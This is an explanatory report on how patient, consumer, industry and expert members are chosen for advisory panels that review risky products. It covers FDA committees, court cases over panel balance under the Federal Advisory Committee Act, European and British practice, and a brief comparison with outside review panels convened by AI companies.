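# Patient, consumer and public representatives on advisory panels for high-risk technology, from drug regulators to AI companies

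## What advisory panels do before a risky product is released

An advisory panel is a group of outsiders whom an agency consults before making a difficult decision. US agencies use such panels when they judge new drugs, recommend vaccines or set air-quality standards. Most members are scientists or doctors, but some panels also include patients, consumers and employees of the regulated industry. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) also consult outsiders before releasing powerful models, but the companies set the terms.

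The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether drugs and medical devices may go on sale in the United States. Its website lists 33 advisory committees, including one for medical devices that is divided into 18 specialist panels. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires federal agencies to make public the papers of outside panels they set up or use. Researchers have therefore been able to count the panels' votes and compare them with the FDA's later decisions.

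### Why an agency asks outsiders

The FDA first turned to outside advisers because its staff could not yet judge whether drugs worked. A 1962 law required the agency to establish that new drugs were effective, not just safe, and it also faced a backlog of thousands of drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) describes how the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to organise panels, which reviewed more than 4,000 drug formulations between 1966 and 1970. The FDA used their findings to take ineffective drugs off the market.

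The FDA kept consulting panels after it acquired the expertise itself, so a lack of expertise cannot fully explain why it uses them. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (1992), the panels are also meant to lend credibility to the FDA's decisions and provide a public forum for controversial questions. For example, two committee meetings on the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) led to the first reports in the popular press linking the drug to heart problems, before it left the market in 2004.

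A panel's effect on credibility is harder to measure. Sheila Jasanoff's *Expertise and Regulatory Science* describes technical advice as strengthening the legitimacy of public decisions. Daval and Kesselheim compare two decisions from 2020. In March the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 without convening a committee, and many people attributed the decision to political pressure. In December it took the first COVID-19 vaccines to a committee, which Daval and Kesselheim believe helped the public accept them. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the evidence for the vaccines was also far better.

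A panel can also give an agency cover for a decision that will anger someone whichever way it goes. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, quoted by Daval and Kesselheim, notes that observers often see the FDA turning to a panel when a case is scientifically or politically harder. Lawrence (2026) reports in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* that some FDA staff thought the agency held certain meetings more for political cover than for scientific discussion. This matters more for a patient or consumer member than for a statistician, because if the agency wants cover, the member's presence provides it whether or not anyone acts on what the member says.

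### Advice and decision

FDA advisory committees make recommendations, but the agency makes the decision. The federal rule, published on FindLaw as *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, gives the FDA's Commissioner "sole discretion" over what to do about any matter a committee has considered. One argument for this arrangement is that the Commissioner answers to the President and Congress, while panel members have no further responsibility after the meeting.

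Daval and Kesselheim found that the FDA's action matched 88 percent of its advisory committees' votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA approved a new drug in 142 of the 147 cases where a committee favoured it, and withheld approval in 40 of the 60 where a committee opposed it. The votes may not have caused these decisions, because the committees and the agency's reviewers study the same data and might have reached the same view separately.

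Whether the FDA looks stricter or more lenient than its advisory committees depends on how long after the vote approvals are counted. After one year, it looked stricter, because it had not approved 22 of the 149 drugs with a positive vote and had approved only 8 of the 66 with a negative vote. With longer follow-up, it looked more lenient, because only 5 drugs with a positive vote remained unapproved, while 20 with only a negative vote had reached the market. For those 20, the wait after the vote was typically about 700 days, compared with a median of 75 days for drugs the committee had backed.

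The best-known of the 20 is aducanumab (Aduhelm), a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA asked its advisory committee whether one trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA approved the drug in 2021, to an outcry from medical, legal and public health experts. In 2025 the FDA went against its advisers in three of seven cases, compared with 16 percent of cases from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* ("adcomm" means advisory committee). Seven cases are too few to establish a trend.

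Except in a few situations listed in statute, FDA leaders also choose whether to convene a committee at all, and FDA staff write the questions. Committees reviewed 59 percent of new drugs before approval in 2011 and 6 percent in 2021. Lawrence counts 38 meetings across the whole agency in 2024 and 14 in 2025. George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, wanted to stop panel reviews of individual drugs altogether and said "I don't think they're needed", as reported in KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. Meetings resumed in 2026 after a gap of nine months. In July, members of one panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides without substantive evidence of benefit or safety, according to Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*.

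### Who sits on an FDA committee

An ordinary FDA advisory committee has nine standing members, including the chairperson, each serving one to four years. Most committees add a consumer representative and an industry representative. The FDA also brings in temporary members for particular meetings when it needs a specialist or wants a patient's view.

| Seat | Who fills it | How long | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
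| Scientific member | A doctor, statistician, engineer or other specialist | One to four years | Yes |
| Consumer representative | Someone active in a consumer or community organisation | Usually a standing seat | On many drug committees; not on device panels |
| Industry representative | Someone who speaks for the regulated industry as a whole, not for one firm | Usually a standing seat | No |
| Patient representative | Someone who has the condition under discussion, or cares for a person who has it | Usually one meeting | Only with relevant technical expertise and no disqualifying conflict of interest |

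GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes two committees that review opioid painkillers. Each committee's charter provides for 11 core voting members, including one consumer representative, and allows for one non-voting industry representative. Temporary members and joint sessions make meetings much larger. The FDA invited about 29 members on average to each of 17 opioid-related meetings between June 2018 and May 2025. Patients and consumers are a small minority on most panels. An analysis of drug meetings from 1997 to 2012, which Daval and Kesselheim summarise, found that consumer representatives cast 7 percent of the votes and patient representatives 5 percent.

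The industry seat is in dispute. In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would stop employees of regulated companies from serving on its advisory committees wherever the law allowed, and would give patients and caregivers a larger role. Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, told an interviewer that he meant to replace the industry employees with patients and caregivers, MedTech Dive reported.

### Why seat people who are not experts

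Some of the questions before a panel have no purely technical answer. If a drug relieves pain in most patients but damages the liver in a few, no trial can settle how much relief justifies how much damage. Pamuk argues in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* that every scientific committee faces a conflict, because its authority rests on neutrality but useful advice requires judgements about values and goals. Somebody therefore has to make value judgements, but that person could be an official who answers to elected politicians rather than a patient. The case for including patients and consumers needs further support, and people offer three different reasons that are easily confused.

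One reason to include patients on a panel is their knowledge. They know how a symptom affects a working day and which side effect would make them give up a treatment, and a clinical trial may have measured neither. A panel that lacks this knowledge should choose several patients with varied and recent experience, because one person's illness may be unusual. They don't need a mandate from other patients. They don't strictly need a vote either, so long as the experts listen, and a good survey of several hundred patients might be more useful than a single patient on the panel.

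Another argument for including representatives is that people who will live with the consequences should have a say in whether the risk is worth taking, even if they know nothing the experts have missed. On this view, the panel should look for everyone the product could hurt, often a wider group than its users. The opioid committees considered misuse and accidental exposure as well as pain relief. A person in chronic pain and the parent of a child who might swallow a stray tablet both carry some of the risk of an opioid, and they may want opposite things from the FDA. A single patient seat would probably go to the person in pain. The case for giving representatives a vote is also stronger on this view, because having a say in the outcome means more than being able to describe one's situation.

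The remaining reason for including these representatives is accountability. A member from outside the agency and the sponsor (the company whose product is under review) can examine the evidence, question both sides and tell the public what happened. Such a member needs an organisation to report back to, independence from the sponsor, and enough training to follow the data. The FDA's description of its consumer representatives closely matches this. Under its *Advisory Committee Membership Types*, they must be able to analyse scientific data, have ties to consumer or community organisations, and act as a link between those organisations and the committee. The agency chooses patient representatives, by contrast, by matching their situation and experience to the meeting, which better suits the arguments from knowledge and exposure.

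One person will rarely satisfy all three. A patient who took the drug in a trial may know the most about it but also feel indebted to the sponsor. A campaigner who can read a statistical appendix may never have had the disease. The FDA's rules make this harder by allowing patient and consumer representatives to vote only if they have technical expertise. Requiring more training makes the agency less likely to find someone who sees the matter as an ordinary patient would.

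The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines an advisory committee as a source of independent expertise, not an advocate for any particular interest. Under the membership rules in Chan Robles' *21 C.F.R. Subpart E—Members of Advisory Committees*, voting members serve as individuals, even if an organisation nominated them, while non-voting members represent outside groups. A consumer representative who gains a vote may therefore lose the formal role of representing any group.

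### The AI case

The developer of an AI model decides whether and when to release it. The company also chooses any outside experts who examine the model, decides what they may examine and for how long, and sets the terms on which they may speak about it. Such a group is a company-selected panel. A company may also let an outside evaluator work on its premises for a time as an embedded assessor. The AI company therefore combines two roles that are separate in a drug review, where the sponsor wants approval and the FDA picks the advisers and makes the decision.

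An AI company has much the same motives as a regulatory agency for consulting a panel, including the wish for protection from blame. The reasons for including non-experts also apply, but choosing them is harder. A drug for a particular disease has an identifiable group of patients, whereas a general-purpose AI model may affect people who have never used it, such as victims of fraud committed with it. The nearest counterparts to patient and consumer bodies are accountability groups, which are organisations outside industry and government that scrutinise AI companies on behalf of the public or people harmed by AI.

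### The five parts of standing

A group's standing is the set of rights it holds in a review. Standing has five parts, and a group can hold some without the others.

- A seat is membership of the panel itself, with the chance to question the sponsor and join the discussion. Members of the public who sign up to speak at an FDA meeting do not have one. They share a hearing that typically lasts an hour.
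- A vote puts the member's own answer on the record. Robert Califf, FDA Commissioner under President Biden, thought committees should not vote on approval, which he regarded as a job for civil servants. The newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills replies that without a vote the agency or the sponsor can more easily put its own gloss on the discussion.
- Sight of the evidence means access to the material on which the decision will rest, early enough to study it. FDA committee members receive briefing papers two to three weeks before a meeting. The public gets them at least 48 hours before.
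- Freedom to publish means that the group can tell the public what it saw and concluded without asking the sponsor or the decision-maker for permission. At the FDA the law does part of this work, since the agency must release the transcript and other papers of each meeting.
- Recourse is what the group can do if the decision-maker ignores it, such as demand written reasons, a second hearing or an appeal. Committee members have little of it at the FDA. Daval and Kesselheim found that the agency does not routinely explain what it does with a committee's advice, and it did not reconvene a committee before approving any of the 20 drugs that had only a negative vote. The right to bring a case in court is a separate matter, which lawyers call legal standing.

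## Setting the panel's legal duty to be balanced

Members of an FDA committee can do little if the agency ignores their advice, but groups outside a committee can go to court over who sits on it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires federal panels to have balanced membership, and organisations that felt shut out have sued under it since the 1980s, usually without success. In March 2026, however, a federal judge suspended 13 members of the national vaccine committee because the health secretary had probably broken the law in appointing them.

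### What a convener settles first

Before looking for members, a convener has to decide the panel's purpose, the questions it will answer, the kinds of people it needs, and what would count as a fair mix. FACA forbids a federal committee to meet until the agency has filed a charter stating the committee's purpose and duties. Agencies traditionally described the kinds of people needed in a second document, the membership balance plan. *Membership Balance Plan Guidance* (2011), from the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees federal advisory committees, required a plan for any committee an agency set up by choice and strongly recommended one for the rest.

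The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a good example because a court has reviewed its paperwork. The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on which vaccines Americans should receive. Its charter requires members who know about immunisation and public health, or have expertise in using, researching or assessing vaccines. Its balance plan also calls for a range of specialties, including paediatrics, nursing, state and local health departments and "consumer issues". Recruitment under the plan used to take about two years, according to Judge Brian Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the ruling that suspended the members. Staff emailed a call for candidates to 30 professional bodies and many other contacts. Applicants sent letters of recommendation and ethics forms, and a steering committee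 reviewed the applications.

Who belongs on the panel depends heavily on the question the agency asks. If the FDA asks a committee only whether a new opioid relieves pain better than existing drugs, parents who fear accidental poisoning have little claim to a seat. Their claim is stronger if the FDA asks whether the benefit justifies the danger. An agency that wants fewer outsiders can therefore ask a narrower question.

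Balance plans have been optional since December 2025, when GSA dropped the requirement from its regulations. ACIP still has its plan. The change matters in court because a written plan gives a judge something to compare a panel's actual membership with.

### What FACA requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) because many citizens and many of its own members thought that advisory committees duplicated one another and lacked proper oversight, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2010). Some also suspected that the committees neglected the public interest, and closed meetings added to that suspicion.

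The act covers any committee, panel, task force or similar group that Congress creates, or that the President or an agency has "established or utilized" to get advice. The group's title makes no difference. A group made up entirely of federal employees is exempt, as are state and local committees that advise state and local officials.

The *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (GSA's official copy, 2013) requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in both "the points of view represented" and "the functions to be performed". The act doesn't define balance or reserve a seat for anyone, although Congress has reserved particular seats on some FDA committees through other statutes. The balance clause is addressed to legislation that creates a committee, and it applies to committees created by the executive branch only "to the extent" applicable. The National Academies point out that the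 act doesn't define that extent, but GSA's regulations apply the balance requirement to agency committees.

The regulations help patients and consumers more than the statute does. They direct agencies to consider the groups that a committee's recommendations could affect, and then to look widely for candidates. A technical committee should include people with relevant "professional or personal qualifications and experience", and "personal" could include a patient whose main qualification is having lived with the disease.

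FACA separately bars "inappropriate" influence over a committee's advice by the official who appoints it or by any special interest. Even a balanced panel could give in to pressure from that official, so balance alone would not satisfy this rule. Murphy did not decide whether Kennedy had influenced ACIP improperly, because the balance claim was enough to support his order.

The remaining duties concern openness. An agency must announce meetings in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and let the public attend and inspect the committee's records. It may close a meeting for certain reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. These duties are much easier to enforce than balance because a judge can readily tell whether a meeting was open. In *Nat. Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee*, government lawyers accepted that outsiders could sue over closed meetings and withheld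 documents, but argued that nobody could sue over balance because no court had yet allowed it.

### Enforcing balance in court

That case, decided in 1983, concerned a committee of business leaders whom President Reagan had asked to find savings in federal spending. Groups representing people on food assistance complained that nobody on the committee spoke for those people. The courts let the groups sue but ruled against them. The judges reasoned that the committee's function was to apply business experience to controlling costs, and that it could do so without anyone who relied on food aid.

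The appeal decision nevertheless contains one of the most useful passages for excluded groups, a statement that Congress wanted some representation for people "directly affected by the work of a particular advisory committee". Murphy relied on it in the vaccine case. Under this reading, such people have standing to sue when an agency ignores the balance rule, but they can still lose once the judge considers the committee's purpose.

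Consumer advocates lost a closer case six years later. The Department of Agriculture had set up a committee to advise on limits for microbes in food. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee*, its members included two professors, two food researchers, six federal employees and six people from private industry. Public Citizen, a consumer organisation, objected that the committee had no consumer advocate.

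In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989), the three D.C. Circuit judges each took a different view. Judge Friedman thought a court could review the committee's balance, but found it adequate for a technical and scientific task. Judge Silberman thought the law gave judges no usable standard, so the choice of viewpoints belonged to the agency. Judge Edwards would have ruled for Public Citizen because he thought a food-safety committee without consumer advocates was unbalanced. Public Citizen therefore lost by two votes to one, although Friedman and Edwards both accepted that courts could hear such a claim.

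Friedman and Edwards in effect disagreed about whether setting a limit on bacteria is a technical task. A microbiologist can estimate how many people a given limit would make ill, but deciding how many illnesses are acceptable is a value judgement. If a judge treats the whole task as technical, consumers lose their claim to a seat on the committee, even though its advice may determine how much risk they bear.

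Several later courts agreed with Silberman. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard a claim from a group that wanted public health represented on industry committees advising the government on trade. The court dismissed the claim because it found no meaningful standard for deciding what balance required. *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* (Walters, 2012) reviewed the case law and found that courts either refused to judge balance or deferred heavily to the agency. Walters proposed that courts focus on how the agency had deliberated about membership.

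Two decisions in 2020 reached the opposite conclusion. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, allowed a challenge to this policy to proceed. The court accepted that an agency could strike many different balances, but held that a judge could still ask whether the agency's choice was fair given the committee's function. That decision binds the federal judges in Massachusetts who later heard the vaccine and climate cases.

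The other was *NAACP Legal Defense Fund v. Barr*, in which the civil rights organisation challenged a presidential commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. A federal judge in Washington found that the commission violated FACA and ordered it to stop work until it complied. In a passage Murphy quotes, he reasoned that Congress had passed FACA "to constrain executive discretion", which suggested that it expected courts to review balance. Silberman's objection was also less troubling on these facts, because a judge doesn't need a formula for perfect balance to see that a policing commission made up only of police, prosecutors and their colleagues is unbalanced.

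### The vaccine committee

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of ACIP on 9 June 2025 and named the first replacements two days later. The American Academy of Pediatrics, other medical organisations and several individual patients challenged the new committee in court. They could object to the legal effects of ACIP's recommendations as well as to the advice itself. Once the CDC adopts the recommendations, for example, they determine which vaccines federal law requires insurers to cover at no charge. During 2025 the new members voted to replace the routine recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines with individual decisions and to weaken the advice on vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B.

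Murphy held that the medical organisations and patients had legal standing because they had a direct interest in ACIP's purpose. He reviewed each member's qualifications and found that only six of the fifteen appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, "even under the most generous reading". The others included a psychiatrist, a paediatric cardiologist and an emergency physician, and Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields. The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and varied clinical and research backgrounds. It offered little evidence beyond the summaries on ACIP's website, and Murphy acknowledged that fuller evidence might show more relevant experience.

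He put nearly as much weight on how Kennedy had chosen them. Appointments that used to take two years had taken less than four months, with limited outreach and no notice in the *Federal Register*. The government gave no reason for departing from ACIP's charter and balance plan. This is close to the approach Walters had recommended. A judge who is reluctant to say which viewpoints a committee needs can still ask why an agency departed from its own statement of what those viewpoints are.

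The ruling is only partly encouraging for patients and consumers. Murphy's reasoning on legal standing would help an excluded patient group bring a case, and his reliance on the balance plan would help if the plan mentioned patients. But he found ACIP unbalanced because it had too few experts, and he wrote that a "committee of non-experts" could not represent the views within the relevant scientific community. An agency could quote that line to argue against lay members on a technical panel, although Murphy was not considering whether one or two patients should sit beside the experts.

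Murphy's order of 16 March 2026 was temporary, pending a full decision. It had three parts:

- It suspended the appointments of the 13 members whom the plaintiffs had challenged.
- It suspended every vote the reconstituted committee had taken.
- It suspended a CDC decision of January 2026 that had cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. This part rested mainly on the CDC's failure to consult ACIP.

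The plaintiffs had asked Murphy to forbid the committee to meet, and the government had suggested removing only as many members as balance required. He rejected both ideas. He thought that removing individual members would amount to choosing a new committee by veto, and that choosing the committee was the agency's job. He also admitted it was a "close call" whether the plaintiffs faced the irreparable harm that justifies a temporary order.

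The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members. At the First Circuit's hearing on 6 October 2026, its lawyer argued that the order had left ACIP unable to meet, because a court might also block any new members Kennedy appointed. Chief Judge David Barron said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address" (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). ACIP had by then cancelled two meetings. The case shows a practical limit of these lawsuits, since a judge can suspend an unbalanced panel but depends on the official who appointed it to create a better one.

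The government has also raised objections that could end the challenge to the appointments. In *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026), its lawyers said the First Circuit could rule that the plaintiffs lack legal standing, or that appointing a member is not a "final agency action". Courts can generally review an agency's decision only if it is final and has legal consequences. If the First Circuit accepted the second argument, excluded groups might have to wait until an agency acted on a panel's advice before they could challenge its membership.

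Before ruling, Murphy asked whether a 2025 Supreme Court decision, *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, meant that FACA no longer covered ACIP. That case concerned a different health panel whose recommendations determine insurance coverage. According to *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the plaintiffs answered that ACIP was still mainly advisory, because its recommendations affected coverage only after the CDC's director adopted them. Both sides agreed that FACA applied. The question matters to anyone who wants patient members to have real power, because a panel with binding votes might no longer count as an advisory committee and so have no legal duty to be balanced.

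### The climate working group

The other major case concerned the Climate Working Group, which Energy Secretary Chris Wright assembled. The administration used the group's report in proposing to repeal the endangerment finding, the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) and the Union of Concerned Scientists alleged in their complaint that the group had worked for months before the government disclosed its existence, and that Wright had chosen every member for their scepticism about climate science.

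Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that the group was not exempt from FACA, because it was a defined and organised body. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he declined to issue a preliminary injunction, reasoning that the plaintiffs had already commented on the group's findings and could challenge any later government decision that relied on its report. On 23 January 2026 he ordered the government to hand over disputed documents.

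A week later Young entered a judgment declaring that FACA had applied to the group. According to the Climate Litigation Database, he was satisfied that the government had repaired the harm to the plaintiffs by disclosing its records, and he dismissed the EPA from the case. The plaintiffs got the declaration and the documents months after the group had finished its report, and their objection to the group's membership did not produce a balanced group. ACIP's opponents got stronger relief, partly because that committee was still sitting and its votes had legal effects that a judge could suspend.

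An FDA drug committee falls between the two. It is a continuing body, like ACIP, but its vote for a drug doesn't put the drug on the market. A patient group left off the committee might therefore find it harder to show that the vote itself had harmed anyone.

### Panels that private companies convene

FACA governs advice to the federal government, so it does not cover a panel that a company selects to advise itself. An AI developer can fill its panel with friendly experts, hold the meetings in private and publish nothing without breaking the act. The Supreme Court, in a passage Murphy quotes, described FACA's main purpose as improving the accountability of committees "established by the Executive Branch".

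The legal position is less obvious when a federal agency uses a private panel's work. The Supreme Court considered such a case in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). A committee of the American Bar Association, the main US lawyers' organisation, privately assessed possible federal judges and gave the Justice Department its ratings. Public Citizen and another group wanted the committee to open its meetings and records. In everyday English, the department plainly "utilized" the committee.

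The court nevertheless held that FACA did not apply. It thought Congress could not have meant to regulate every private group whose opinion an official seeks, and noted that the bar association had formed the committee itself, without federal money. Three justices thought the word "utilized" covered the committee, but agreed with the result because applying FACA would have intruded on the President's constitutional power to nominate judges.

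The D.C. Circuit has since interpreted "utilized" to mean that an agency actually manages or controls the group. In *Byrd v. EPA* (1999), the EPA paid a contractor to assemble experts to review a document on benzene's health risks. The EPA suggested some names, but the contractor chose the final members, and the court held that the panel fell outside FACA. An agency can therefore pay for expert advice and use it without having to balance the panel, as long as someone else runs it.

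An AI company would therefore not bring its panel under FACA just by sending the panel's report to a federal agency. That could change if the agency asked for the panel, chose its members and directed its work, because the agency would then seem to be the one convening it. If a federal agency set up its own panel of outsiders to review AI models, FACA would apply unless Congress made an exception.

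A company could also copy FACA's rules into its own panel's charter and promise to seat people whom its models might harm. A group left out would still have no claim under FACA and would need another legal basis for a complaint, such as a contract with the company giving it a right to a seat.

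## Recruiting and choosing patient, consumer, industry and expert members

At the FDA, who chooses a panel member depends on the type of seat. The agency picks the experts. Consumer organisations vote on the consumer representative from a shortlist drawn up by FDA staff. Industry bodies agree on a representative among themselves, and the FDA picks patient representatives separately for each meeting. Part 14 of the FDA's regulations sets out much of this, and notices in the *Federal Register* add the deadlines.

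### Experts and industry representatives

Anyone may nominate an expert to an FDA committee, and experts may nominate themselves. The FDA requires scientific members to be technically qualified in their field and experienced in interpreting complex data. The agency chooses freely among the qualified candidates, without a vote by any outside body, and appoints them for terms of up to four years. Leaders with strong views on a subject can therefore change a committee's likely advice by changing its members, as long as they meet the duty to keep the membership fairly balanced.

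The FDA lets industry organisations choose their own representatives. It publishes a notice inviting organisations to take part, then sends those that reply a list of the nominees. They have 60 days to agree on one person, and the Commissioner chooses only if they fail. An FDA page archived in 2009 describes this as selection by "a committee of peers" and gives the usual term as four years. Under the regulations, non-voting members must restrain their advocacy and not put undue pressure on their colleagues.

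Companies therefore have more control over their seat than consumers or patients have over theirs, but the industry representative cannot vote on the questions before the committee. This matters less than it might seem, because the sponsor also sends its own staff to present the case for the product.

### Consumer representatives

The FDA's *Request for Nominations for Individuals and Consumer Organizations for Advisory Committees* (2025) describes how the agency fills a consumer seat. Anyone can put a name forward, with a CV and a list of the consumer or community organisations in which the candidate is active. Organisations that want a say in the result have to register separately. The procedure then runs as follows:

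1. A consumer organisation writes to the FDA within 30 days of the notice to say that it wants to take part.
2. Within the next 45 days, FDA staff compile a list of these organisations and send each one a ballot with the CVs of at least two nominees whom the agency considers qualified.
3. The organisations return their ballots within 30 days, and the nominee with the most votes "ordinarily" gets the seat.

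The notice is inconsistent about the first deadline. Its opening gives organisations until 28 July 2025, 45 days after publication, but elsewhere it gives them 30 days. With the 45-day deadline, filling a seat takes about four months, plus the time the FDA needs to check the chosen nominee's finances and complete the appointment.

Only organisations vote, so people who nominate themselves cannot. Consumer health offices in federal, state and local government may also take part in the selection. To register, an organisation need only send a letter of interest, and the notice sets no conditions on its funding. A disease charity that depends on drug companies could apparently register as easily as a consumer union that takes no industry money.

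Staff influence the result most when they decide which nominees are qualified. The FDA has five criteria. A candidate must have ties to consumer or community organisations, be comfortable with technical data, know how studies are designed, be able to discuss a product's risks and benefits, and be able to judge whether it is safe and works. Only the first concerns consumers. A research director at a charity would easily meet all five, but someone who has spent twenty years helping people injured by medical devices might not know how studies are designed. The technical criteria are useful because a member who cannot understand a trial will struggle to challenge the sponsor's account of it. But they also favour people whose careers resemble those of the scientific members.

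### Patient representatives

The FDA recruits patient representatives, who can be patients or caregivers, into a standing pool without a ballot. It trains them and calls on one when a committee is due to discuss a relevant condition. They serve as special government employees, so they must follow federal ethics rules and can see confidential material.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Role of Patient Advocacy in the AdComm Process* lists some of the criteria for patient representatives on FDA advisory committees. They need personal experience of the disease, as a patient or main caregiver, and must know about most of the treatment options and research for it. They must also be impartial, so they cannot, for example, own stock in a company that an FDA decision could affect. These criteria favour people already active in patient organisations, because they are the most likely to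 have kept up with the research.

The FDA began working with patients in 1988, through an office that coordinated its work on AIDS, and appointed the first patient representative to a committee within five years. Some committees still have no patient representative. The Federation, a science policy organisation that interviewed 30 current and former committee members in 2024, recommends one on every committee that reviews medical products. It also describes members' complaints about opaque recruitment and too little training as recurring themes, but does not say how many people raised them.

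The FDA's Patient Engagement Advisory Committee consists entirely of patients, caregivers and people from patient organisations. It discusses general questions about medical devices, so a patient who wants to influence the decision on a particular product needs a place on the specialist panel reviewing it.

### Who may vote at the FDA

Voting rights vary with the type of product as well as the type of member.

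| Member | Drug committees | Device panels | Tobacco committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific or medical expert | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consumer representative | Yes, on many committees | No | No consumer seat as such, but a member representing the general public votes |
| Industry representative | No | No | No, although the industry has three seats |
| Patient representative | Only with technical expertise and no disqualifying conflict | Usually not | No reserved seat |

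The June 2025 notice sought consumer representatives for 13 drug committees and 13 device panels. The representatives would have a vote on the drug committees but not on the device panels, because when Congress set up the device panels in 1976, it gave consumers and manufacturers one non-voting seat each. There is no obvious reason why a consumer representative should have a vote on a heart drug but not on a heart valve.

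In a 2009 law, Congress also set the membership of the tobacco committee. Nine of the 12 members vote: seven health professionals or scientists, one government official and one representative of the public. The three nonvoting members represent large manufacturers, small manufacturers and tobacco growers. Having three seats lets different parts of the industry disagree openly, which would be harder if one person represented them all.

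### Patient and lay members in Europe and Britain

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, gives patient organisations full seats on four of its scientific committees. The committees for rare-disease medicines and children's medicines each have three patient members, the committee for gene and cell therapies has two, and the committee that monitors drug safety has one. The European Commission appoints them after a public call and, for most of the seats, consultation with the European Parliament. They vote on the same terms as the scientists, but each committee also has a member from every EU country, so the patients are heavily outnumbered. The EMA's main committee, which recommends whether most new medicines should go on sale, has traditionally had no patient members, though it can invite patients to give their views.

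European patient members therefore have two advantages over most of their American counterparts. They serve for years, so they can learn how a committee works and remember its past decisions. The body that appoints them is also separate from the agency they advise. The FDA usually invites a patient representative to a single meeting, where its own staff will present.

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments are worth paying for. It uses lay members and patient experts to do a job that the FDA often gives to one person. Lay members sit on NICE's committees for a fixed term and help decide on every treatment. NICE recruits them by open advertisement, and they vote like everyone else if a committee cannot reach consensus. Patient experts come to discuss one treatment, usually after a patient organisation has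 nominated them. They describe the illness and answer questions but have no vote.

This arrangement addresses a problem the FDA has never fully resolved. People with a disease know best what it is like, but may find it hard to judge a new treatment for it impartially. NICE doesn't ask its patient experts to make that judgement, and it doesn't expect its lay members to have had the disease. The drawback is that the people with the most at stake take no part in the committee's final decision.

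The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses British fertility clinics and embryo research, goes furthest in reserving places for people outside the field. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, doctors and people involved in fertility treatment or embryo research must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the members. The chair and deputy chair are not included in that count and must come from outside those groups. The government's health secretary appoints the members, who vote on decisions that bind clinics.

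The Act specifies only who cannot be a lay member. Lay members don't have to represent patients, and may be lawyers, bishops or broadcasters. The rule is easy to check, and it prevents the professionals from outvoting everyone else, which they can do on any ordinary FDA committee. It suits a body set up to settle ethical questions about embryos, but would be harder to defend for a panel whose main task is to judge whether a trial was sound. Lay members' independence is also limited by that of the minister who appoints them.

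### Vacant and disputed consumer seats

The FDA has often failed to fill its consumer seats, although its ballot for choosing members seems fair in design. The June 2025 notice listed 29 consumer seats that were vacant or soon would be, 25 of which the FDA needed filled "immediately". Many had been empty for some time. The FDA's *Request for Nominations for Individuals and Consumer Organizations for Advisory Committees* (2024), published that December, had marked 12 voting seats as needed immediately, and all 12 appeared in the June notice with the same label. They included the seats on the cancer drug and heart drug committees and on both committees that review opioid painkillers. The two notices were five and a half months apart, longer than the ballot should take.

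The notices do not explain the delay. Perhaps too few qualified people came forward, or too few organisations registered to vote. A new administration also took office three weeks after the December notice, which may have stalled appointments. The FDA can fill a vacancy at a meeting with a temporary consumer representative, but the organisations following the committee will not have voted on that person.

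Critics also object to who fills the occupied seats. At the FDA's public listening session on its committees on 13 June 2024, several speakers described the consumer seats as either vacant or filled by people from academia, industry or patient groups (Sutter, 2024, *Advisory Committee Consumer Reps Often Fail To Represent Consumer Interests*). The FDA published another call for consumer nominees the same day.

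One of the speakers represented the Patient, Consumer, and Public Health Coalition, an informal alliance of more than 30 organisations. In *The Patient, Consumer, and Public Health Coalition Testified*, Phillips (2024) argued that "very few" consumer representatives met the FDA's own standards. The coalition said that many could not analyse scientific data, and that many had such strong ties to industry or to the products under review that they belonged in the patient or industry seat. Phillips also criticised a meeting earlier that year on an Abbott heart device, saying that most of the committee had received payments from Abbott or done research it funded, and that the FDA had not disclosed this although the information was in a federal database.

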